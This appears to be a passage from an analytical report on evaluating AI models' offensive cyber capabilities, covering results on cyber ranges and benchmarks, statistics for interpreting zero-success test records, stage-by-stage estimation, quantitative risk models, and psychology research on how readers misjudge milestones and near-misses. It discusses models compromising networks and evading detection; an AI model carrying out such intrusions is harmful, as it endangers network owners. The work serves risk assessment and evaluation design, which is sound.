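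How close Sol came to succeeding is important but unknown. Thesis9 relays AISI's comment that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, but does not report how far it got. If Sol usually took over the corporate and management sections and then stalled at the research section, the difference between the two models could be due to one bottleneck. If it rarely got beyond its starting point, Astra must have improved at many things. Reporting which sections each run reached would distinguish these cases, even without a list of steps to count.

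Zero Energy alone also cannot show a jump in the full sense. These completions came from AISI's first use of the range, so there was no earlier trend to compare them with. A trend would need results from several older models, ideally with a count of how far each one got.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's tests

Irregular's testing is a better place to look for a trend, because the company ran both models on the same tests and scored them by success rates. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three suites. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular sorts these challenges into tiers by predicted difficulty. CyScenarioBench tests whole operations, and the Atomic Challenges test single skills.

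| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol solved 34 of the FrontierCyber challenges and Astra solved 86. Readers would conclude that nothing had changed between the two models if they followed only the Elite tier, or that everything had if they followed only Zero Energy. Either way they would be relying on a binary milestone, and these milestones differ mainly in how difficult their designers happened to make them.

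The difficulty labels are doubtful. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty did not match what was hard for that model. The predictions fit Astra better, although it still did better on Hard than on Medium. It would therefore be unwise to assume that Elite is the next step up from Hard and estimate from the Hard results when a model will reach it.

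The average success rate on CyScenarioBench more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, from 27% to 59%, but the number of scenarios solved at least once changed much less. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, and Astra later solved 9 of 10. The comparison is rough because Irregular changed the set in between, but most of the gain seems to have been in reliability. The binary milestone of ever solving a scenario understated the improvement because Sol could already solve most of them occasionally.

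On the Atomic Challenges, the binary milestone even ranks the two models wrongly. Sol solved all 22 challenges at least once in Irregular's earlier assessment, while Astra solved 20, although Astra's average was as high or higher in every category. Astra averaged 100% in two of the three categories, so its two unsolved challenges must both have been in evasion, which includes avoiding detection by security tools. Sol may have solved those two only rarely, or Irregular may have changed the challenges between the two assessments.

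Changes to a test can also distort the apparent size of a gain. In its first assessment, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or just under 10%. On a later version of the suite, Sol solved 15% and Astra solved 38%, a gain of about 2.5-fold. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's original score would make the gain look fourfold.

The gain from Sol to Astra passes the first test, since the averages rose substantially on two of the three suites. It also appears across tests from different designers. On ExploitBench, where the strongest American models had averaged about 76% in July, OpenAI reports a score of 100% for Astra. The evasion score barely changed, however. This is compatible with the completions on Zero Energy, because that range had no active defenders to evade. Together, the two results suggest that a network with active defenders could still be harder for Astra than Zero Energy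 was.

Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI, by contrast, describes Zero Energy as hardened and says its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical for cyber security. The two organisations evidently use "hardened" for different levels of protection, which is a reason to describe a test network's defences instead of relying on a label.

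Irregular had found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, and the step from Sol to Astra was clearly larger. However, one earlier step is weak evidence of a trend, and Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line of models. If that was already true of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the gap between Sol and Astra could reflect a difference between products as well as progress over the summer.

### Whether anyone expected it

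Models solved Zero Energy sooner than its builders expected. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

This surprise is some evidence of a jump, but AISI's trend implied that the range would soon be outdated. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons would slightly more than double during the five months it took to build the range. For the range to last another year after that, its designers would have had to build it for models with time horizons about 12 times as long as those available when they started. By May, AISI also knew that two models had exceeded that trend.

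De Zoete's remark gives no date by which he expected a model to succeed, so nobody can calculate how far the result beat his expectation. AISI would have had difficulty making a more exact forecast. Thesis9 notes that AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot put a number on how much harder. Without that number, forecasters cannot convert a trend in time horizons into a date for the first solve.

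AISI has also repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. A forecast based on good use of the available evidence should be about as likely to be revised down as up, so repeated upward revisions suggest that AISI's forecasts were too cautious from the start. If so, part of each apparent jump reflects that caution, and a result that is a jump compared with AISI's forecasts can be roughly what a less cautious forecaster would have predicted.

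The NCSC used stronger language in the title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which it published on the same day as AISI's results. The change from Sol to Astra was large enough to justify "major step change" on Irregular's scenarios and on Zero Energy, but the two models were almost level on evasion, which matters a great deal to an organisation that monitors its network.

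## Near-misses and the chance of success before any success is seen

Until April 2026 no model had completed The Last Ones, so AISI's record of completions could not show whether one was close. A near-miss is an incomplete result that raises the estimated chance of completion soon or with more resources. A high step count alone does not make a result a near-miss, because a model can complete most of the steps and still be unlikely to complete the rest.

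### Four kinds of nearness

Two hypothetical models attempt a 32-step attack. One, the stuck model, passes the first 30 steps in every run and always fails at step 31. The other, the erratic model, has a 90% chance of passing each step it reaches, and its run ends at the first failure.

| Kind of nearness | Stuck model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps passed in a run | 30 of 32, every time | 8.7 of 32 on average |
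| Probability that one run finishes | 0% | 3.4% |
| Resources: result of 100 runs | no completions | 97% chance of at least one |
| Time: what the next model might do | finish 81% of runs, if it passes each of the last two steps 90% of the time | finish 19% of runs, if it halves the failure rate per step |

The stuck model completes many more steps on average, but only the erratic model is dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can keep trying. At $85 a run, the price for Opus 4.6, the attacker would spend less than $2,500 on average before the erratic model finished. In a ten-run test, there is a 71% chance that no run would finish. Someone comparing average step counts would then rank the erratic model far below one that cannot complete the attack.

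Whether the stuck model's result is a near-miss depends on why it stops. If it lacks a skill, the next model may have that skill, and a skilled attacker could do the last two steps by hand today. If it runs out of tokens, further attempts on the same budget would all fail at the same point, but a larger budget might be enough.

Plotting scores against tokens helps to show whether a model might succeed with more resources. McFadyen and colleagues point out that if the curve is still rising at the token cap, the test has measured only part of what the model can achieve. A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean the model has reached its limit, because time limits or caps on turns can also flatten it. They recommend testing a wide range of budgets, since high budgets show what well-funded attackers could do and low ones show what almost anyone could do.

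Nearness in time is the hardest kind to see in advance. Opus 4.6 turned out to be close in this sense, because about two months after its release Anthropic announced a model that could finish The Last Ones.

### What a clean sheet can rule out

A clean sheet is a test record that contains no successes. For n independent runs without a success, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still compatible with the record at one-sided 95% confidence:

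p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the chance of success is about 26%, and the two-sided 95% interval goes up to 31%. For larger numbers of runs with no successes, the one-sided limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

If p is at this limit, an attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts (k) to the evaluator's runs (n).

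| Attacker's attempts | Limit after 10 clean runs | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the limit is always 95%. The evaluator would need about 29,800 runs without a success to lower it to 1% for an attacker who makes 100 attempts. At $85 per run, that would cost about $2.5 million.

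These figures are upper limits, and the true chance may be zero. But a less pessimistic calculation still gives high chances. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, then after ten failures the chance of at least one success would be 48% in the next ten attempts and 90% in the next hundred. That assumption gives too much weight to high success rates for a very hard task, so the real chance is probably lower, but ten runs cannot show how much lower.

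Even a long run of failures can be misread. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, gives the example of 128 failures in a row, for which the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 2.3%. It calls success on such tasks "effectively a zero-probability event". That is reasonable for someone who will try once, but a 2.3% success rate gives about a 90% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

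Readers can apply these formulas only if they know the number of runs, which developers count in different ways. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one Anthropic result is a count of tasks that the model attempted 30 times each, while a Gemini report allows between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. For a single unsolved task, the upper limit on the success rate is 45% after five attempts and 9.5% after 30. A 0% reported without the number of runs could even be a small success rate rounded down.

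Evaluators can also use cost to express what a result of zero successes shows. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, a success cost $224 on average, and Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved. When no run succeeds, Irregular wants evaluators to report what they spent before stopping, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2.

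The clean-sheet formula implies with 95% confidence that the expected cost of a success is at least about a third of what the evaluator spent, if the attacker's runs cost the same. Ten failed runs at $85 each therefore show only that the expected cost is around $330 or more. Ten failures are also weak support for Irregular's view that having no successes is a likely sign of a capability threshold, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all ten runs about 90% of the time.

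### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Since thousands of runs are usually too expensive, researchers have tried to forecast success over many attempts from a small sample. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across a benchmark's tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters. They fit this curve to the number of successes on each task, then use it to calculate the share of tasks the model would solve within k attempts. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks, because the easy ones provide little information about what changes after hundreds of attempts.

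The forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. But the method assumes that every attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure would break that assumption and might succeed sooner.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that any such forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of solving one task on each attempt and a 0.01% chance of solving another. In 16 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve neither. In 1,000 attempts, it has an 86% chance of solving the easier task and a 10% chance of solving the harder one. They prove that results from n attempts per task do not, in general, determine the success rate over more than n attempts, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

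In published data with 10,000 attempts per problem, records of only 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. A check of the beta curve that allowed for small undetected chances of success on unsolved problems found that the curve overstated the failure rate in three of the four cases and understated it at least 85-fold in the other. For a dangerous capability, overstating failure is the worse error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

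A record of no successes sometimes reflects a real limit, or something very close to one. In the same data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 programming-contest problems, out of 140 tested.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would ever give harmful chemical or biological instructions in response to many thousands of prompts. They measured the probability that each test prompt would produce the harmful text, rather than only whether it did, so even failed prompts gave them useful information. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest (after a logarithmic transformation) and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

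One method used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts give developers false reassurance. The tests used only prompts written in advance, so they didn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

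A developer can calculate how likely a model is to produce a given piece of text, but nobody can directly calculate how likely it is to complete a 32-step intrusion. The closest equivalent for a long task is to measure the model's chance of passing each part.

### Testing one stage at a time

Full runs often provide no evidence about the end of a task. With the erratic model, there is only about a one-in-three chance that any of ten runs gets past step 30. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in 2024, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, went on to test. It works as follows:

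1. The evaluator divides the task into stages that the agent must pass in order.
2. For each stage, the evaluator prepares a state in which the earlier stages are already complete, using either a human-written solution or the record of a run that got that far.
3. The agent attempts each stage many times from its prepared state.
4. The evaluator multiplies the success rates together.

Each rate is conditional on having passed the earlier stages, so the product is the chance of completing the whole task:

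P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 10,000 runs, so 400 full runs would almost certainly produce no successes. If the evaluator instead divided the 400 runs equally among the stages, each stage would produce about ten successes, and the resulting estimate of the agent's chance of completing the task would usually be right to within a factor of two. The method would also distinguish the two invented models, because if both started just before step 31, the erratic model would pass that step nine times in ten and the stuck model would never pass it.

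Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks of two to eight stages each, such as debugging a program or working out who had failed to bring a gift to a party. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each stage, so the researchers could compare the method's estimates with observed success rates.

The estimates were good when a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every stage in order. In nine of the ten tasks, the observed rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten observed rates fell outside the interval, and all seven were higher than the estimates. On one task, the estimate was 56% and the agent succeeded in 91% of runs. On the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1% and the agent succeeded in 3 of 100 runs.

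Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which could be chance. The larger ones occurred because the agents sometimes reached the right answer without passing every stage as the designers had planned, and the method gives no credit for other routes. Both models are now very old, and the tasks did not involve hacking, but Opus 4.6's results on ExploitGym show that alternative routes are still a problem.

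Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback method for tasks where stages did not help. At each point the model proposes several next actions and an expert picks the first useful one. The further down the list that action is, the more the estimated chance of success falls. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on every task. Even when the model's top proposal is right, the formula halves the estimate. On a task that only required doubling a number repeatedly, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%.

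### When failure does not erase progress

Tests of individual stages can also produce no successes. On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four stages, two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every stage. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that what such a record shows about someone who keeps trying depends mostly on what the agent loses when it fails.

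If the agent has the same chance of passing every stage, 40 failures are compatible with a chance of up to 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass four stages in a row, which at 8.8% each has a chance of about 1 in 16,600. The record then supports a claim that the risk of completion stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at a stage. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

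An attempt here means one try at one stage. The limit with a full reset is 166 when counted in complete runs from the start. Finding the figure of 185 required a computer search over unequal pass rates, while a simpler formula gives 169.

The gap widens quickly with more attempts. If an agent has an 8.8% chance of passing each stage and starts over after every failure, it has less than a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, compared with 98% if it keeps its progress.

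The next table shows how many attempts a clean sheet supports at the 1% risk limit, using the simpler formula for the full reset.

| Stages | Failures at each stage | Attempts if failure resets progress | Attempts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With a full reset, going from four stages to six raises the limit from 169 attempts to more than 222,000. The designer chooses how many stages to define, and could make a record with no successes look much more reassuring by dividing the task more finely. The added reassurance is justified only if the task actually requires the agent to pass every stage and to start over from the first stage after any failure.

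Most intrusions are probably closer to the case in which progress is kept. An intruder who has stolen a password still has it when the next step fails, unless a defender notices and changes it. Nobody defends The Last Ones, so an agent there can usually retry a failed step and starts over only when a new run begins. For an undefended network, 10 attempts is therefore a better guide than 185. Active defence is valuable partly because it forces attackers to start again.

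Both limits also depend on the assumption that at every point in a real attack, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next stage is no higher than it was from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and stage tests cannot check it. The assumption could fail if an agent that has entered a network has learned things that the prepared state leaves out, or if the agent improves with each failure. The model also excludes alternative routes, which caused the underestimates that Højmark and colleagues found.

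A shared cause of success can also break the assumption. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of understanding how a network is organised, and passes both stages of an attack if it does and neither if it doesn't. Tested separately, each stage would have a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the agent would complete the full attack 10% of the time. For stages that full runs reach, evaluators can partly guard against this error by comparing how often agents pass after getting there themselves with how often they pass when started there.

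### From step estimates to expected harm

Estimates for each step can also feed a quantitative risk model, even for attacks that no AI system can complete alone. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine such estimates with other information about attackers and their victims:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

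The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of passing each step. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year at an attack with four steps, which they pass 50%, 40%, 50% and 20% of the time. They succeed in 2% of attempts, or 20 times a year. If each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. An AI system that doubled the chance of passing the last step would raise this to $40 million. If it also let each group make twice as many attempts, the expected harm would be $80 million, even though the system had never completed the attack by itself.

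*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. The researchers broke each attack into steps and asked how the chances would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on Cybench or another security benchmark. For one kind of attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then gave new estimates. For the other eight, language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates. Each estimate was a range, so the researchers repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to obtain a distribution of possible harm.

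In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. The experts disagreed much less about the chance of passing a step than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage, though probabilities have less room to vary. The weakest part of the analysis is converting a benchmark score into the chance that a real attacker passes a step, because this relies on judgement and there is little data to check it against. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

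If an AI system fails a step ten times and the evaluator enters its chance of success as 0%, a model of this kind gives an expected harm of zero for an attack that relies on the system for that step, whatever the other numbers are. A range from 0% to 26% reflects the evidence more fairly. In the example with 50 groups, replacing the 20% for the last step with 26% gives an expected harm of $26 million a year.

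## How readers interpret milestones, trends and near-misses

A range such as 0% to 26% helps decision-makers only if they read it correctly. Psychologists have studied several mistakes that readers might make with such results. Their experiments concern climate change, hurricanes, space missions, icy roads and coloured marbles, and none used AI evaluations, so every conclusion here about AI results is an inference from another field.

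### Yes-or-no records of a gradual change

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers generated the two sets of data with matched correlations, so the trend over time was equally strong in both. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

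The people who saw the lake record gave ratings 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperature record (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the averages as 7.5 out of 10 for the lake group and 6.6 for the temperature group. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, so the effect is real but not large. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the other group had seen any temperatures. The same team got a similar result with 235 people and real records from five lakes.

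In a further experiment, the researchers looked for the cause by asking 398 people whether they noticed a changepoint, meaning a point where the pattern obviously shifted, and if so in which year. In the lake group 73% saw one, compared with 56% in the temperature group, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw a changepoint rated the impact of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of sudden shifts.

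Suppose winter temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of two degrees, and a lake freezes whenever a winter is colder than a fixed threshold. While the average is two degrees below that threshold, the lake freezes in 84% of winters. After four degrees of steady warming, it freezes in 16%. Although the warming was the same every year, a chart of whether the lake froze each winter goes from mostly yes to mostly no, and a reader will be tempted to mark a turning point somewhere in the middle.

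The illusion may not be the whole explanation, because the charts differed in subject as well as form. Losing a skating tradition probably means more to most people than a temperature rise of a degree or two. The researchers accept that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also play a part. More than half of the temperature group also saw a changepoint, so a continuous chart doesn't reliably stop people from seeing breaks in a gradual trend.

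Whether the effect is welcome depends on what the reader needs to know. Liu and colleagues see it as a remedy for apathy, and one of them, Rachit Dubey, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people", since both charts represent the same amount of warming. That is a fair defence of the higher impact ratings, because the ice loss is a real effect of the warming, but a weaker defence of the perceived break. Someone who believes that the climate changed abruptly in 1985, say, will look for something that happened that year and may expect the next change to be abrupt too.

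Graphics that attract attention can also make readers less accurate. *Know Your Stripes?* tested climate stripes, a popular graphic that shows each year's temperature as a coloured bar. Participants already greatly overestimated past and future temperatures, and the stripes did not make their estimates more accurate. People seeing such a graphic for the first time gave even higher estimates. The stripes vary in shade, so they are not strictly a yes-or-no format, but they rely on the same kind of visual contrast.

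The lake experiment suggests that people who read about Claude Mythos Preview's first solve of The Last Ones would perceive a larger and more sudden change than people who read only about the gain in average steps. If anything, the illusion should be stronger for a first solve than for the lake. The lake froze in some winters and not in others throughout the record, so a careful reader could get some sense of how the frequency was changing. But a record of whether any model has ever completed a task can change only once, so it will look like a sudden break even if progress was gradual.

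Before the first solve, every entry in the same record is "no". Liu and colleagues did not test a chart that showed no change, but such a chart seems very unlikely to alarm readers. A binary milestone therefore probably makes readers too calm before the first completion and too quick to see an abrupt change after it. A chart that marked each run as finished or unfinished would be more like the lake record, and would at least let readers see completions becoming more common.

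### When a failure is reassuring

The phrase "the model failed to complete the attack" describes something bad that did not happen. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied how people respond in such cases. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near-miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. A near-miss in an AI evaluation need not involve chance.

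In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, although only luck had prevented a failure. In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about past near-misses. People with near-miss information were more inclined to take the riskier option. They felt less at risk, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

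*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the work to natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts, like members of the public, behaved less protectively after a near-miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane.

Near-misses do not always have this effect. In *Close encounters*, a later paper by the same group, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near-misses, which people take as a sign that they can withstand the danger, from "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. People who see an event as a resilient near-miss take fewer precautions against the next hazard than people who don't. Information about how close the event came to causing harm counteracts this. Dillon believes the difference lies in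 how dangerous the hazard feels, since people's estimates of its likelihood do not seem to change.

On this account, "the model failed to complete the attack" should make readers less cautious. The sentence mentions only that the harm didn't happen, which encourages the resilient reading, and "failed" suggests that the model lacked the ability. "The model took over most of the network before it ran out of tokens" could describe the same run, and should make readers more cautious. If Dillon is right that feelings of danger matter more than probabilities, adding an accurate completion rate to the first sentence might not fully correct the impression it leaves.

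Reading a near-miss as a sign of resilience is especially hard to justify for a test like The Last Ones, because the network had no defenders who could have caused the agents to fail. *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, notes that it is unclear what counts as a near-miss in cyber security, and uses the term for potentially successful attacks that someone or something stops just in time. Nothing stopped the agents on The Last Ones except their own limits and their token budgets. Their failures are therefore no evidence that a company could withstand the same attack.

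Some evidence instead suggests that near-misses make people more cautious. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* describes an experiment in which people who had a near-miss were significantly more likely to choose the safer response to a security problem, at least when the options were framed as gains. Cyber security is closer to AI cyber evaluations than hurricanes are, so this result deserves some weight. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland, 106 of whom had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Depending on the type of hazard, 78% to 91% of those students reported a higher perception of risk, and the association between close calls and risk perception was statistically significant. But the survey cannot show that close calls made students more wary, since students who do more dangerous work probably have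 more close calls and also know that their work is dangerous.

Because these results conflict, it is risky to predict how a particular reader will react to an incomplete run. It seems safer to conclude that the description matters than to claim that near-misses shift readers' judgments in a particular direction. A simple, direct test would be to describe the same ten runs to two groups of officials, reporting completions to one and steps to the other, and ask both how soon they expect a model to finish.

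Alarming descriptions can also be inaccurate. The hypothetical erratic model, which usually stops early, is more dangerous than the stuck model, which always fails at step 31, even though the stuck model's result sounds like a disaster that almost happened.

### Chains of likely steps

Readers who see step-level results have to work out what those results imply for the whole task, and people are bad at this calculation. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Participants overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Their choices suggested that their estimates for the whole series stayed too close to the probability of each event in it.

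A gamble that pays out only if seven events with a 90% chance all happen will win 48% of the time, slightly less often than a coin toss. Someone whose judgement is drawn towards 90% will still prefer it to the coin toss. A gamble that pays out if at least one of seven events with a 10% chance happens will win 52% of the time, but it looks much less likely to win.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured the first error. They had 29 students learn the share of solid-coloured marbles in five boxes by watching samples, then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. On average, the estimates were 18 percentage points too high. After a second round of sampling, the students were better at ranking the combinations by likelihood, but their estimates were still 17 points too high. In another experiment,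 displaying the separate probabilities as a memory aid reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The sample was small, but Nilsson and colleagues write that hundreds of studies have found this kind of overestimation. However, most of those studies checked whether people's estimates were consistent with one another, and far fewer compared the estimates with the true probabilities.

Nilsson and colleagues found that most of their participants seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower probability, someone who averages 80% and 95% this way gets 83%, while the correct answer is 76%.

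The error would be much larger for a long attack. An agent that passes each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time finishes only 19% of its runs, but a reader who averaged the chances would estimate 95%. The marble experiment used only two events, so it cannot show that people would estimate as high as 95% for 32 steps. Most readers would presumably lower their estimate because the task is long, but probably not by enough.

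Readers who overestimate completion can still be surprised, because they would also underestimate how much a small improvement matters. If the chance of passing each step rises from 95% to 98%, someone who averages will expect about three percentage points more completions, but the actual rate rises from 19% to 52%. Readers who expected frequent completions and then saw none in ten runs might also decide that the step scores were meaningless, or that an unknown barrier was keeping them safe, when the ten failures could be bad luck.

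Bar-Hillel also found that people underestimate the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts, which matters when attackers can keep trying. With a completion rate of 2%, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts will probably succeed at least once, even though 2% sounds negligible. The same reader could therefore be too worried by a high pass rate per step or too relaxed about a low completion rate, depending on which number the evaluator published.

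### Results on either side of a cut-off

Statisticians have long complained that readers treat a p-value just below 0.05 as a discovery and one just above it as nothing, even though the evidence hardly differs. In a standard two-sided test, a p-value of 0.04 means the estimate is 2.05 standard errors from zero, and 0.06 means it is 1.88.

*Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) measured how much readers' confidence in a result changes between those two values with several kinds of chart. In the first experiment, which presented results from a single sample, confidence dropped by 0.15 to 0.30 on average, depending on the chart. The drop seemed to be much smaller in the second experiment, though it was still largest with the ordinary confidence interval, drawn as a line from its lower limit to its upper limit. The effect seems to be real but to vary a lot with the task, and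 nothing in the experiments suggests that a better chart would always prevent it.

Such cut-offs could easily distort comparisons between AI models. One more completion by Mythos Preview would have made its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 statistically significant, and a reader who relies on the usual cut-off would then have seen a clear difference between the models instead of none.

End-to-end completion is also a cut-off, although it is reasonable to treat it as special when the attacker is unskilled. Models on either side of it may differ less in ability than their results do in consequences. On The Last Ones, for example, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 fall on opposite sides of the cut-off but have almost the same average step count.

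### Warnings that do not come true

If evaluators respond to these problems by warning about every promising failure, some warnings will be wrong. People may then ignore later ones, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game about icy roads. The analysis covered 354 people, most of them students, who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most participants had a computer aid that recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group.

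Even ideal advice produced many false alarms. The aid with the 20% threshold recommended salting on 45 nights, but the temperature stayed above freezing on 29 of them. An evaluator can likewise be right to issue a warning even if no harm follows, when preparing takes little effort and the possible harm is large.

People trusted the aid less when it gave more false alarms. On a six-point scale, average trust was 2.33 for the aid with the 10% threshold and 2.76 for the one with the 40% threshold, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. But compliance was highest at the 20% and 30% thresholds, perhaps because the aid with the 40% threshold, though the most trusted, missed too many freezing nights.

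Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% to avoid false alarms made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But giving people the probability of freezing along with the advice improved the quality of their decisions by about three-quarters of a standard deviation and their trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different game. They assigned 240 students to eight groups and had them choose, in each of 100 rounds, whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing a larger sum. Some saw only the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. Recommendations worked better when they supported what people would sensibly have done without a forecast. Probabilities were better at persuading people to do something else, because false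 alarms damaged the credibility of recommendations more. Giving both captured most of the benefits of each.

A warning about an AI model usually asks people to depart from a default, such as releasing the model on schedule or leaving a security budget unchanged. Bolton and Katok's result therefore favours including a probability. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues that compliance with volcano alerts falls most when people read them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Booz Allen forecast that most models would reach its autonomous frontier within six months. If readers take that as a promise and only a handful have reached it by March 2027, they could become less likely to act on later warnings.

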